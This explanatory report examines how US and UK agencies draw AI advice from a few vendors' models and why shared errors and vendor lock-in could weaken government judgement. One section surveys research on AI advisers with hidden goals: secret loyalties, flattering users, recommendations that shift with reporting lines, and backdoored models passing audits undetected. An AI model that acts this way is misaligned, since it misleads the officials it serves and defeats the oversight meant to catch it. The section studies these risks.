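# Government reliance on a few AI vendors and the loss of independent advice

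## How a few companies' models reach officials' desks

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a written request. Officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere now use these models to draft letters, summarise reports and analyse evidence. A small group of companies makes the most capable general-purpose ones, known as frontier models. OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. "Vendor" here means the company that makes a model and controls its versions, prices and terms, even when a reseller or cloud firm holds the government's contract.

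The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs shared services for the US federal government, offers other agencies a platform called USAi, where staff can chat with models or build them into their own software. USAi's *API Documentation* lists 27 models from five companies, with ten each from OpenAI and Anthropic, three each from Google and xAI, and one from Meta. Not every agency has access to all of them.

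People who ask these models for text keep some of it for themselves and pass some up, as a briefing or a set of options, to someone who has to make a decision. Several organisations handle the text on the way, and they differ in what they can see and change.

### The path of one briefing

Suppose the head of a US agency must decide by Friday whether to renew a subsidy for rural clinics. An official has one afternoon to review two evaluations of the subsidy and forty letters from the public, and opens USAi.

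The vendor trained the model months earlier. That training determines most of what the official will get back, including which facts the answer can draw on and up to what date, how cautious it sounds, and which considerations come first when someone asks whether a subsidy works. The vendor also writes a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. It knows nothing about the clinics briefing, but it probably has more influence on the content than anyone later in the chain, because every customer starts from the same trained model. Some of this influence is unintended. Developers train a model, test it and correct the problems they find, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can end up with habits nobody chose. A more serious case is misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

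The model runs on a cloud firm's computers, partly because of security accreditation. OpenAI and Anthropic were still waiting for federal approval in August 2025, and FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* described how they reached agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds in the meantime. USAi uses both of those clouds and Google's, so Google is both a vendor and a host.

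A host's access to prompts and answers depends on the model and the customer's settings. Microsoft states that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI or to the other companies whose models it hosts on these terms. Microsoft's own software screens them as they pass, and authorised employees may read flagged material unless the customer has an exemption. Customers with severe or repeated violations can lose access. Amazon's arrangements vary more from model to model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models for up to 30 days and checks it automatically. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to three recent models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so Amazon keeps all prompts and answers for these models for up to 30 days and its staff may read them. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic does not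 receive them.

That last point is new. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Amazon pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic itself. An accurate answer to the question of who can read an official's prompts can go out of date within months. (USAi does not list the Fable models, and a government contract may vary a cloud firm's standard terms.)

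A host can also block an answer. When agencies build their own tools on USAi, Microsoft's filter screens traffic to the OpenAI and xAI models for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. GSA adds no safeguards to those that come with the Google, Anthropic and Meta models. A question about casualties in a bombing could in principle go through on one model and return an error on another.

The government platform is the next step, and the first point at which civil servants can shape the answer. They do this mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that is placed before every conversation and that the user usually does not see. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* lists system prompts among the safety measures the agency's team built in. One of the lines USAi has published describes the model as no expert in government policy, procurement or law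 and limits it to general guidance. Another reads: "Redirect users' requests around potentially controversial or polarizing topics quickly." These are ordinary precautions, but the clinic subsidy may well be controversial, and an official who asks about it could get an answer that avoids the contested part. The same could happen to every other official on the platform, probably without their knowing that the instruction exists.

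GSA also picks the models. One of its officials told FedScoop before the August 2025 launch that the agency would be a "curator of sorts", and it can withdraw a model that falls short of its standards. The choice of default may matter more than the number of models offered. GSA's *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools* covered the first five weeks of an earlier in-house chatbot, in spring 2025. Of the 3,959 employees who tried it, 82% used only the default model. They used it lightly, with a median of six prompts each, and habits may have changed since. USAi's *Chat* now advertises a tool for sending the same prompt to several models, which would help officials who choose to use it.

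Other departments have built their own platforms, some with more layers. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reported that the department's chatbot, StateChat, runs on technology from Palantir and Microsoft. Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026) reported that the department now uses its playbook to recommend the same general design to other agencies, advising them to create one shared platform that can house several products.

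GSA has given two accounts of who can read the clinics conversation once it is on USAi, and they appear to conflict. The *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* states that vendors have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents, while each agency's administrators can read their own agency's logs for a limited time. GSA (2026), a privacy assessment of the agency's own use of the platform, lists "AI Service Providers" among the recipients of prompt and response content, for processing only and with a ban on training. Both accounts can be true if the recipients are the cloud hosts, or if a vendor's model processes text that the vendor's staff cannot open. USAi's *Console* also shows managers usage trends and the key topics their staff raise.

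The vendor shapes the model's answers but cannot read them. An agency administrator can read only that agency's answers. GSA's platform team runs the service but says it does not own or manage its partner agencies' conversations. It is therefore not obvious who would be responsible for noticing if the same slanted answer about subsidies appeared in six agencies in one week.

The official chooses which documents to upload and how to word the question, then can rewrite, check or discard the resulting draft, but nobody else has to check it. GSA states in the privacy assessment that nobody independently verifies the model's output unless the process that uses it includes a check, and it tells staff to review what they get. *Redbox*, the record that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in April 2025 for a similar assistant, likewise left the checking to the user.

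On Friday the agency head reads two pages with the official's name on them. The agency head can reject them or send them back with questions, but nothing on them has to show that a model was used. *Ministry of Defence* (Pollard, 2025), a defence minister's written answer to the British Parliament, describes this last step in that ministry. Officials may use approved AI tools for background research and editing, officials draft and approve all ministerial correspondence, and a minister signs it off. The signature establishes who is responsible but not how much of the analysis a person did, and the ministry could not readily find out. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, from a freedom-of-information reply, that the ministry does not centrally track such use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates.

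Some government staff skip most of these stages and use commercial AI tools directly. In November 2026 Downing Street confirmed that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and said that nobody had used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). When headquarters is slow to provide tools, American diplomats find commercial ones for themselves, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

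### Advice and clerical work

How much the path matters depends on what the official uses the model for. In clerical uses, such as translating a letter, turning rough notes into sentences or shortening a speech, the model changes the form of something whose content a person has already settled. Advisory uses affect what a decision-maker believes about the facts or the choices. They include summarising evidence, drafting options, analysing replies to a public consultation and forecasting a policy's effects.

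A rough test is to ask what would happen if the output were wrong. A badly shortened speech would be embarrassing, but a summary of the clinic evaluations that left out the one with poor results could change the decision, and the person deciding would have no reason to suspect the omission.

Officials use the same chatbot for clerical work and for advice, and usage figures rarely separate the two. When GSA surveyed its staff in 2025, those who had used its chatbot mostly reported using it for drafting and editing, summarising, and research. Research is advisory almost by definition, and the other uses could be either. Personnel administration can also be advisory. Reuters reported that the State Department would use StateChat to pick the members of the panels that decide on promotions, and promotions depend heavily on who sits on those panels.

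Clear examples of AI in advisory work are easy to find. US diplomats report what they learn abroad in formal cables, and State Department personnel produced an average of 6,300 a day in 2023. The department's chat tool, which supports the research and drafting behind these cables, has reached 62,000 employees, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a success story from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which paid for the work. In London, the team behind the 2025 Strategic Defence Review used AI to help analyse more than 8,000 responses, some 2.2 million words, according to Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome*. Outsiders could not learn whose model it was because the review's secretariat refused to name it, saying that disclosure would probably harm strategy and operations, according to Army Technology's *AI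 used in UK defence review stays unnamed*.

Some governments have tried to write the distinction into rules. The 2025 ChatGPT guidelines from HHS, the US health department, barred staff from entering internal deliberative or pre-decisional content. The same list also covered health records and classified material, so the purpose was evidently secrecy, but a model that never receives deliberative material cannot give much advice on it. Hosford (2026) reported in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the media. According to the Foreign Service Journal article, whose author is enthusiastic about AI, diplomats already use an AI "briefing companion", but such tools are not for high-stakes use.

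### What an independent adviser adds

Independent counsel here means advice from people who do their own analysis and do not depend on the source they are checking. In the clinics case, it might come from an economist down the corridor who has read both evaluations, or a regional manager who knows that one of the clinics closed in March.

The economist catches errors, and the regional manager supplies information that no document contains or that is too recent for the model. Models can be well out of date. When the State Department switched StateChat from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at the president's direction, the chatbot's knowledge cutoff moved back from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. Either colleague can also contradict the official, which takes some standing as well as knowledge. A model will list objections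 to renewing the subsidy if the official asks, and the official can delete the list, whereas a colleague can insist on an objection or put it on file.

Governments recognise this need. The British defence ministry set up an outside AI ethics panel in 2021 to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" (Ministry of Defence, *Laying the Groundwork*, 2025). The Strategic Defence Review paired its AI analysis with human panels to challenge the submissions. USAi advises agencies that reviewers need enough context and authority to correct or reject a result. Human advisers often fall short of this, and many tell ministers what they want to hear.

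A second opinion is much less valuable when it isn't independent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model's draft contains a serious error in one briefing out of ten. A colleague who reads the evaluations herself catches four in five of these errors, so one briefing in fifty still contains one after her check. Another colleague, short of time, checks the draft against a summary from the same model. If the summary tends to omit whatever the draft omitted, he catches almost nothing, and the error rate stays close to one in ten even though two people have approved the text. Officials are under real time pressure, and one benefit DSIT hoped for from Redbox was fewer "review points".

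The same arithmetic applies across agencies. If ten agencies face similar decisions, and each relies on an analyst who is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, then on average one agency errs. The chance that all ten err is one in ten billion. If a single shared model replaces the analysts, and it is exactly as accurate, always gives the same answer and goes unchecked, the average stays the same. But now all ten agencies err together one time in ten, and none errs the rest of the time. This is an example of correlated influence, in which one source moves many decision-makers in the same direction. The example is extreme, because real officials edit, disagree with and ignore advice, and real models vary their answers. How close governments are to this extreme depends on whether a shared model in fact moves many officials together, and whether governments are losing the people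 who would notice its mistakes.

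## The case that shared AI advisers endanger government judgement

Some researchers think governments are moving towards that extreme. None of them has set out the whole argument in one place, but between them they supply every step. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Officials in many offices consult the same few models.
2. Those models tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.
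3. Officials carry the mistakes into their briefings and decisions.
4. Governments employ fewer people who do their own analysis and could catch the mistakes.
5. Therefore, when the models are wrong about something, many offices get it wrong at once and nobody notices.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If different companies' models made different mistakes, officials could catch many of them by consulting a second model. If officials ignored the models' advice, the mistakes would not affect their decisions. And if every department still had its own economist with time to read both clinic evaluations, someone would usually spot the problem.

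A shared model's errors matter even if officials don't always follow it. In the earlier example, ten agencies share a model that is wrong one time in ten. If each agency adopts a wrong answer only half the time and otherwise gets it right, each errs one time in twenty. Five or more agencies would then be wrong together in about one in 16 rounds of decisions, compared with about one in 16,000 if the agencies relied on ten independent analysts with that same error rate.

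### Where the premises come from

The oldest part of the argument is about hiring software. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decisions of one kind are made with the same model or closely similar ones. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) warned of "outcome homogenization", in which the same people are turned down everywhere because every employer's software misjudges them in the same way. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service. The paper gives as one reason for monoculture that few organisations can afford to build their own system.

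That work is mainly about fairness to the people affected by the decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) deals with the quality of the decisions. It shows mathematically that a group can decide worse overall after everyone switches to one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone and no unusual shock occurs. The paper models several organisations choosing from the same applicants, so the result applies best to agencies competing for the same staff or contractors. Its implications for a health department and a defence ministry working on unrelated problems are less clear. Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture in general, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) still grants that a varied set of algorithms pools more information than a single one of the same quality.

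Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, applied the idea to advice. When many people consult the same few models, he argued, "their errors become yoked to the model's biases". He named three conditions for harm: the models have systematic biases, models from different companies share them, and people absorb them. On forecasting questions he found clear evidence for the first two. He found no clear sign that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had absorbed the models' biases, though his test was too weak to rule it out. Metaculus forecasters are also better than the models he tested, which makes them unusually hard to mislead, and probably harder to mislead than an official with one afternoon to read forty letters.

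*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. Officials interpret rules with some discretion, their superiors can question them, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. The paper argues that these checks weaken as AI takes over the work, even "without any coordinated power-seeking" by the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect humanity to permanently lose control of its own institutions if nothing stops this process.

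Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians might go on making the decisions but "may increasingly look to AI systems for advice on what legislation to pass", on how to write it and on what the existing law is. Any review of the AI's work might also depend on AI, like the hurried colleague's check of the clinics draft. The paper also gives two reasons to expect fewer human advisers. Some leaders will like having AI systems that remain under control, because these don't build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience. And once people expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to spend years learning it.

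*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. That is a fair objection to the end point they predict, but the narrower claim about advice doesn't depend on continued progress, which would, if anything, reduce the number of shared mistakes. Even if models stopped improving tomorrow, officials could keep using them while departments kept losing analysts.

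Recent versions of this concern focus more on how AI advice shapes values and what it leaves out than on factual errors. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a few developers nudging the values of whole populations as having "no clear precedent and no established governance framework". The paper also accepts that AI advice can improve poor decisions and sometimes expose people to a wider range of views, and it asks what the alternative would have been. An overstretched office might otherwise have had no analysis.

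A small exercise suggests how different companies' models could share an omission. For Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a researcher at the think tank wrote several scenarios and put them to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, an aide to a US senator asks which two or three of about a dozen health bills to prioritise. The researcher hoped the models would point out that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously even though it wouldn't win votes. A couple of them mentioned this in passing. In the most serious scenarios, the models tended to launch into detailed analysis and rarely asked whether the user should slow down or consult more people. The researcher spent a couple of days on the work, used their own ideal answers as the yardstick, and describes the conclusions as very tentative. If they hold up, all three companies'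 models are weak where a good human adviser is most useful.

### A model with goals of its own

The argument so far has covered only models that make unintentional mistakes. The more alarming version is about a model that has a goal and advises hundreds of offices at once.

An AI adviser's hidden goal could be an accident of training, as in misaligned AI, or someone could have planted it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had already treated secret loyalties as a route to seizing power. That paper is about coups rather than briefings, but the two are connected because people who seize power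 illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, including advisers and officials who might object, and AI could remove that need. At least one vendor shares this concern. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" needed for such a power grab, and to refuse to help.

Something similar has happened in one well-known case with a deployed model. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the work by Kwon and colleagues, users found in July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk runs, said the behaviour was unintended.

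A slight preference in a model affects every conversation it has, so the effects add up across departments even if the copies never communicate or agree on a plan. Anthropic makes a related point about Claude's answers, which it describes as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send similar messages.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models in 5,757 trials, asking them for investment recommendations at a fictional company. The facts about each investment stayed the same. Only two sentences in the system prompt changed, which told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. In all eight models, the recommendations shifted with the reporting line.

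But this experiment also shows why a shared disposition doesn't always push everyone the same way. A model that favours its own supervisor will favour ten different supervisors in ten agencies. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, similarly found that in all 30 kinds of decision tested, the model framed its advice to suit what users were already inclined to do. Such flattery reinforces people's existing inclinations. It moves a whole government in one direction only if its officials already lean the same way, which is fairly common within one administration. Otherwise, the model would have to favour a fixed target, such as a particular company, country or policy.

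### Why no single official would notice

Suppose officials often ask a model, when the arguments are evenly balanced, whether to renew a supplier's contract or invite new bids. A fair model recommends renewal in 50% of its memos, while one slightly biased towards the supplier does so in 52%.

An official who reads 100 of these memos should expect two extra recommendations to renew. That excess is too small to serve as a warning, because a fair model would recommend renewal 52 or more times in about 38% of such batches by chance.

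To find the tilt reliably, someone would have to compare two large groups of memos, one from the suspect model and one from a model known to be fair. The usual formula for the number of memos in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the tilt's size, so detecting a tilt half as large takes four times as many memos, about 39,000 per group. An official who received one contract memo every working day would need 39 years to collect 9,800, and would still need a second group to compare them with.

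Across 100,000 memos, meanwhile, the same tilt changes about 2,000 recommendations, all in the supplier's favour.

Governments produce text on this scale. The State Department's 6,300 cables a day would exceed 9,800 recommendations within two days if each cable counted as one. But real memos concern different questions, so they are hard to compare fairly, and USAi's logs are split up by agency.

If every case was a close call, the 2,000 changed recommendations may not matter much. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) consider a broader form of this doubt, that a nudge from a model may count for little compared with leaders' own priorities and companies' need to please customers. They reply that people often ask for advice before they know what they want, which leaves the adviser plenty of room to influence them. They add that market pressure has little effect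 in rare situations, such as the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and didn't pass it on, although protocol required him to. If a tilt appeared only in crises like that, there would never be 9,800 memos to examine for it.

### Whether testing would find the tilt

Someone testing a model before deployment has advantages that the official lacks. She can ask it the same contract question 9,800 times with one supplier's name and 9,800 times with a rival's, keeping everything else fixed. *Loyalty Capture* did much the same with reporting lines, and found its effect with fewer than 6,000 trials.

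The best objection to the alarmed view is that a consistent tilt in one widely used model should be easier to find and correct than the scattered prejudices of thousands of officials, because testers can rerun a model thousands of times. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about discrimination in hiring, where a single algorithm ties outcomes directly to one set of rankings. Comparing rival vendors' models offers a further check. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on defending against planted loyalties, argues that one person is unlikely to get into every leading laboratory at once. If Claude had a hidden loyalty, Gemini and GPT probably wouldn't share it, and giving all three the same problem should expose the difference. The essay also estimates that only about 25 people and institutions are high-priority suspects, few enough to test one by one.

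This answer works well against a planted loyalty to a well-known figure, but less well against goals that models acquire by accident. The same essay concedes that misalignment may be correlated across companies, because they all face the same unsolved technical problem, and models with the same bias won't expose one another.

Testers also have to know where to look. If they check 1,000 topics for a two-point tilt at the 5% level, about 50 fair topics would look suspicious by chance. To prevent that with a stricter threshold, they would need roughly 30,000 memos per group, or 60 million for all the topics. A model that leans by 20 points on one memo in ten and is fair on the rest has the same 52% average, but a tester who knows which tenth to check needs only about 90 memos per group.

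A model might also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. In an experiment described in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a model that anyone can download and modify, to favour a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access, who could see only the models' inputs and outputs, failed to tell them from normal models. Direct questioning never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. The researchers installed these narrow loyalties on purpose, so the result doesn't show that frontier models have any, but it does show that a clean audit of this kind is weak evidence that they don't. Because models may learn during training to conceal misbehaviour, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, try to draw out what a model knows through an alternate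 personality.

Running the comparison would therefore probably reveal a crude bias towards a named company, but probably not a bias on a subject nobody thought to list. Writing a good list requires people who know the subjects well enough to guess where a biased answer would do damage, such as the regional manager who knows which clinics have closed. If governments lose those people, they will be worse at both designing the tests and evaluating the memos.

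## The case that the danger is small or lies elsewhere

Two groups reject this argument. Some think shared models do little harm and may well improve government. Others agree that governments depend too heavily on a few vendors, but they worry much less about what the models tell officials than about a foreign government or a company cutting off the models, raising the price or changing the terms.

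### Why one shared algorithm may do little harm

Hedden and Raghavan, both at MIT, give the fullest defence of shared algorithms. They compare monoculture with "polyculture", in which each decision-maker uses a different algorithm, and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Most of their analysis concerns hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics who complain of the same people being turned down everywhere overlook how many jobs there are. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, ten people end up jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Under a single ranking, the runner-up for the first job gets the second. A critic might answer that one biased algorithm could put a whole minority group in the bottom ten, while ninety separate ones are unlikely all to do so. But with separate algorithms, people can miss out without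 coming last on any firm's list. A candidate whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Which system is more likely to shut out a whole group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms' biases, and Hedden and Raghavan see no obvious reason to prefer one set of assumptions.

They are equally unmoved by worries about agency, meaning people's power to improve their own prospects. If every firm uses the same algorithm, a rejected candidate can't polish her application and try a firm that judges differently. They reply that a decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications, and that the chance to keep applying tends to favour people with more time and money. Another possible objection is that a single algorithm gives everyone the same target to game, but candidates facing many algorithms might just pick one firm and game its algorithm.

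They concede much more on information. They simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which firms could see each candidate's true quality only roughly. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that all shared one estimate of the same accuracy, because together they had more information. Firms did best with an "ensemble", in which they all used the average of the separate estimates. This is still a monoculture, since every firm follows one ranking, but each hiring decision draws on all the firms' information, and independent errors tend to cancel out. A single system can therefore match the variety of many if it is built by combining them.

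Hedden and Raghavan add that the people algorithms replace were never fully independent of one another either. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent, so their mistakes are also correlated.

### What carries over to policy advice

The reply about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs, and policy advice usually has no such limit. Six agencies can all accept the same mistaken view of rural subsidies, because one agency's accepting it doesn't stop the others from doing so. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this problem with the example of film awards, where every jury could give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would exclude more people. They also accept that their reply fails if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Much of government works that way. A licensing body generally approves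 everyone who meets the standard, so an applicant whom a shared model misjudges can't count on moving up the list. The reply is stronger where agencies divide a fixed pot of grants.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument also depends heavily on competition. A firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks gains an advantage, so firms have a reason to gather their own information. Where firms can choose freely, Hedden and Raghavan report, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach, and usually the gap is much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also proves a limit on the loss in a hiring market with advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, though it leaves open whether other kinds of monoculture pose one. But a government department doesn't lose customers when it repeats another department's mistake.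 Auditors, journalists and opposition parties apply some pressure, though often after the decision has been made.

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is about learning, and it has more force in government than in hiring. Suppose there are two schemes for bringing nurses to rural areas, and the better one happens to have a few bad early results. If every agency consults the same record and picks whichever scheme looks best so far, nobody tries the better one again or learns that it is better. If groups of agencies learn separately, one of them may stick with it long enough to see it work. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough run of decisions, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. The problem is milder in hiring because firms can't all employ the same top-ranked person and have to try others, whereas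 agencies can all choose the same scheme. In settings like that, the two researchers say, the theorem is a strong reason to favour variety.

The problem shrinks considerably if even a few people ignore the chatbot's recommendation or want different things from it. Officials who distrust the chatbot may therefore be helping their colleagues.

Gaming a shared model looks like a worse problem in policy than in hiring. A lobby group that learns which phrasing gets its points into the model's summaries can use that phrasing in every public consultation at once. Using several models together would make this harder, because the group would have to influence their combined output.

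The ensemble is also the hardest part to reproduce. An agency could ask several companies' models the same question, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that on many tasks equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about individual people. Useful variety is therefore possible in principle, but averaging won't remove errors the models share or add information none of them has. In the simulation, the ensemble pooled estimates that each firm had made independently. The closest equivalent in government would be to ask the economist down the corridor, the regional manager and their counterparts elsewhere for their own assessments and combine them. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may be infeasible even in hiring, where canvassing every manager might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. A simple vote could also outvote the one adviser who knows that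 a clinic closed in March.

Their defence therefore works best for a government that still has plenty of independent advisers to pool.

### What governments expect to gain

Governments themselves make a more practical case, starting with the time AI models save. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 147 hours, or four working weeks, to read the 2.2 million words sent to Britain's Strategic Defence Review. Eight readers could finish in half a week, so a well-staffed review could manage without a model. But an official with one afternoon to read forty letters and two evaluations may have to leave some of them unread. An office that had no analyst may gain even from an imperfect draft. If every office makes fewer mistakes than before, a government might reasonably accept that the remaining mistakes will occur in many offices at once.

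Another attraction is consistency. Two clinics with the same results should get the same answer whichever official handles their cases. Hedden and Raghavan think algorithms can certainly make decisions more consistent, though they note that many people doubt algorithms will reduce bias. The benefit is clearest where officials apply one rule to many similar cases, and less clear for policy advice, where a minister may learn more from two colleagues who disagree.

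Officials also cite savings and quality. An official told FedScoop that OneGov, the GSA programme that negotiates software prices for the whole federal government, has saved $1.6 billion. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in July 2026 that the government would keep using the best technology because "that is what our public services and economy demand".

Finally, governments stress that a person still decides. The British defence ministry, for example, says that officials approve every ministerial letter. In *Abdicated Judgment*, which examines agencies' use of AI to buy things, the American procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman thinks tools that summarise or organise information may pose manageable risks. She thinks the harder problems start when the tools are used for evaluation, which procurement law presumes a person will do. But the two uses are hard to separate, because deciding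 what to leave out of a summary is part of evaluating the information.

### The danger of losing the supply

People who worry about supply care less about what the clinics briefing contains than about whether the chatbot will keep working and how much it will cost. In a House of Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), one MP proposed defining sovereign technology as technology that a foreign power could not switch off.

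In August 2025, Matthias Bauer, director of a European trade policy think tank, was highly sceptical that the Trump administration would shut off access to American-owned IT and cloud systems. A House of Lords Library briefing (2026) presents his view alongside that of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online. The group imagines a row over trade or Greenland in which President Trump could "swiftly close down the UK's government" by shutting off these systems. Bauer made his comment before the US government temporarily restricted access to some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. By November 2026, *Locked in*, a report from the British think tank IPPR, called it "a realistic possibility" that critical systems get cut off.

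A company can cause trouble without any help from its government. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, argued that a government that can use AI only on one vendor's terms "has rented access", and that people elsewhere can revise those terms. The House of Commons science committee warned of lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier because leaving costs too much, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its reliance on a few large technology firms. Free offers can make this worse. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, criticised a deal under which Google was to train British civil servants at no charge. A government source had told *The Guardian* that because no money was changing hands, there was no public tender, which is where the government would normally compare suppliers.

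ProPublica compared today's discounted AI with security upgrades that Microsoft once gave federal agencies for free. After installing them, agencies had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees, because switching to a competitor was cumbersome and costly. Microsoft said its only goal was to meet an urgent government request for better security. The AI vendors' promotional prices under OneGov will end too. Greg Barbaccia, then the outgoing federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he didn't expect renewals to cost $1 but did expect vendors to justify the new price with usage data.

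In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) counts weak exit rights and unchecked vendor dependency among the real gaps in federal AI buying, although she thinks GSA's proposed remedy puts too much into one clause. Tillipman (2026) also examined an OpenAI contract that permits "any lawful use" of the company's models. She argues that OpenAI's control of the cloud the models run on, and of the safety systems around them, could restrict the government more in practice than the written limits Anthropic had sought.

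People who share this worry disagree about the remedy. The European Commission says the EU relies on outside countries for more than 80% of key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In June 2026 it proposed a law that would assess cloud and AI services for sovereignty under one EU-wide framework. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that full self-sufficiency is too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible, and that governments should aim to have real options instead. IPPR wants Britain to pool its strengths with other middle powers until the group becomes indispensable. British ministers say the problem is narrow supply chains and single points of failure rather than dependence on any one country. That distinction matters for a government that buys from three American companies, because it has several suppliers but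 all of them are under US jurisdiction.

None of these remedies would necessarily make the advice better. A British model used in every department would be safe from a foreign cut-off, but every department would still get the same mistakes. The same goes for a shared open-weight model, which a government can download and run without its maker. A slanted briefing can also go unnoticed for years, unlike a cut-off, which people notice the day it happens.

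The two dangers are connected, because a department that has let its analysts go will struggle both to spot a wrong answer and to refuse a price rise. An essay in Lawfare describes governments handing work to systems that can substitute for human deliberation at a time of "decimated state capacity", and predicts that procurement decisions will become policy decisions.

### The questions of fact

Much of this disagreement turns on seven questions that evidence could help to answer:

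1. How concentrated is supply? If departments spread their work across many unrelated suppliers, both a shared error and a cut-off would do less damage.
2. Do different companies' models make the same mistakes? If they mostly don't, an official could get much of the benefit of an ensemble by consulting two or three.
3. Do officials follow what the model says? The assurance that a person decides is worth little if that person nearly always agrees, including when the model is wrong.
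4. Does a shared model differ from the briefings, newspapers and consultants that officials already had in common? Some of the alarm may be about an old problem.
5. Are governments losing human advisers? Those who remain can check the advice, and can carry on if access ends.
6. Who can change what the model tells officials? Sovereignty campaigners mostly fear that someone will switch the models off, but a vendor or a government might also alter the answers.
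7. Do procurement rules and buying from several vendors help? A good contract could secure the price and the right to leave without correcting a single error that the vendors' models share.

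## How dependent US civilian agencies are

US civilian agencies can buy frontier models from four vendors at prices the government has negotiated centrally, and in 2025 all four charged a dollar or less. Two have since started charging for use. How much that matters depends on how heavily agencies now rely on the models, which the official figures measure poorly.

### The OneGov offers

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots for $1 per agency under OneGov, GSA's price-negotiating programme. Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini, and in September xAI charged $0.42 for 18 months of Grok. An agency that took all four offers would have paid $2.89. Anthropic's offer extended to Congress and the courts, and GSA announced that agencies would get Claude for up to a year, with new models as Anthropic released them and technical help to fit it into their daily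 work. xAI promised engineers to help agencies set up Grok, and GSA said the deal included an "upgrade path" to Grok subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits.

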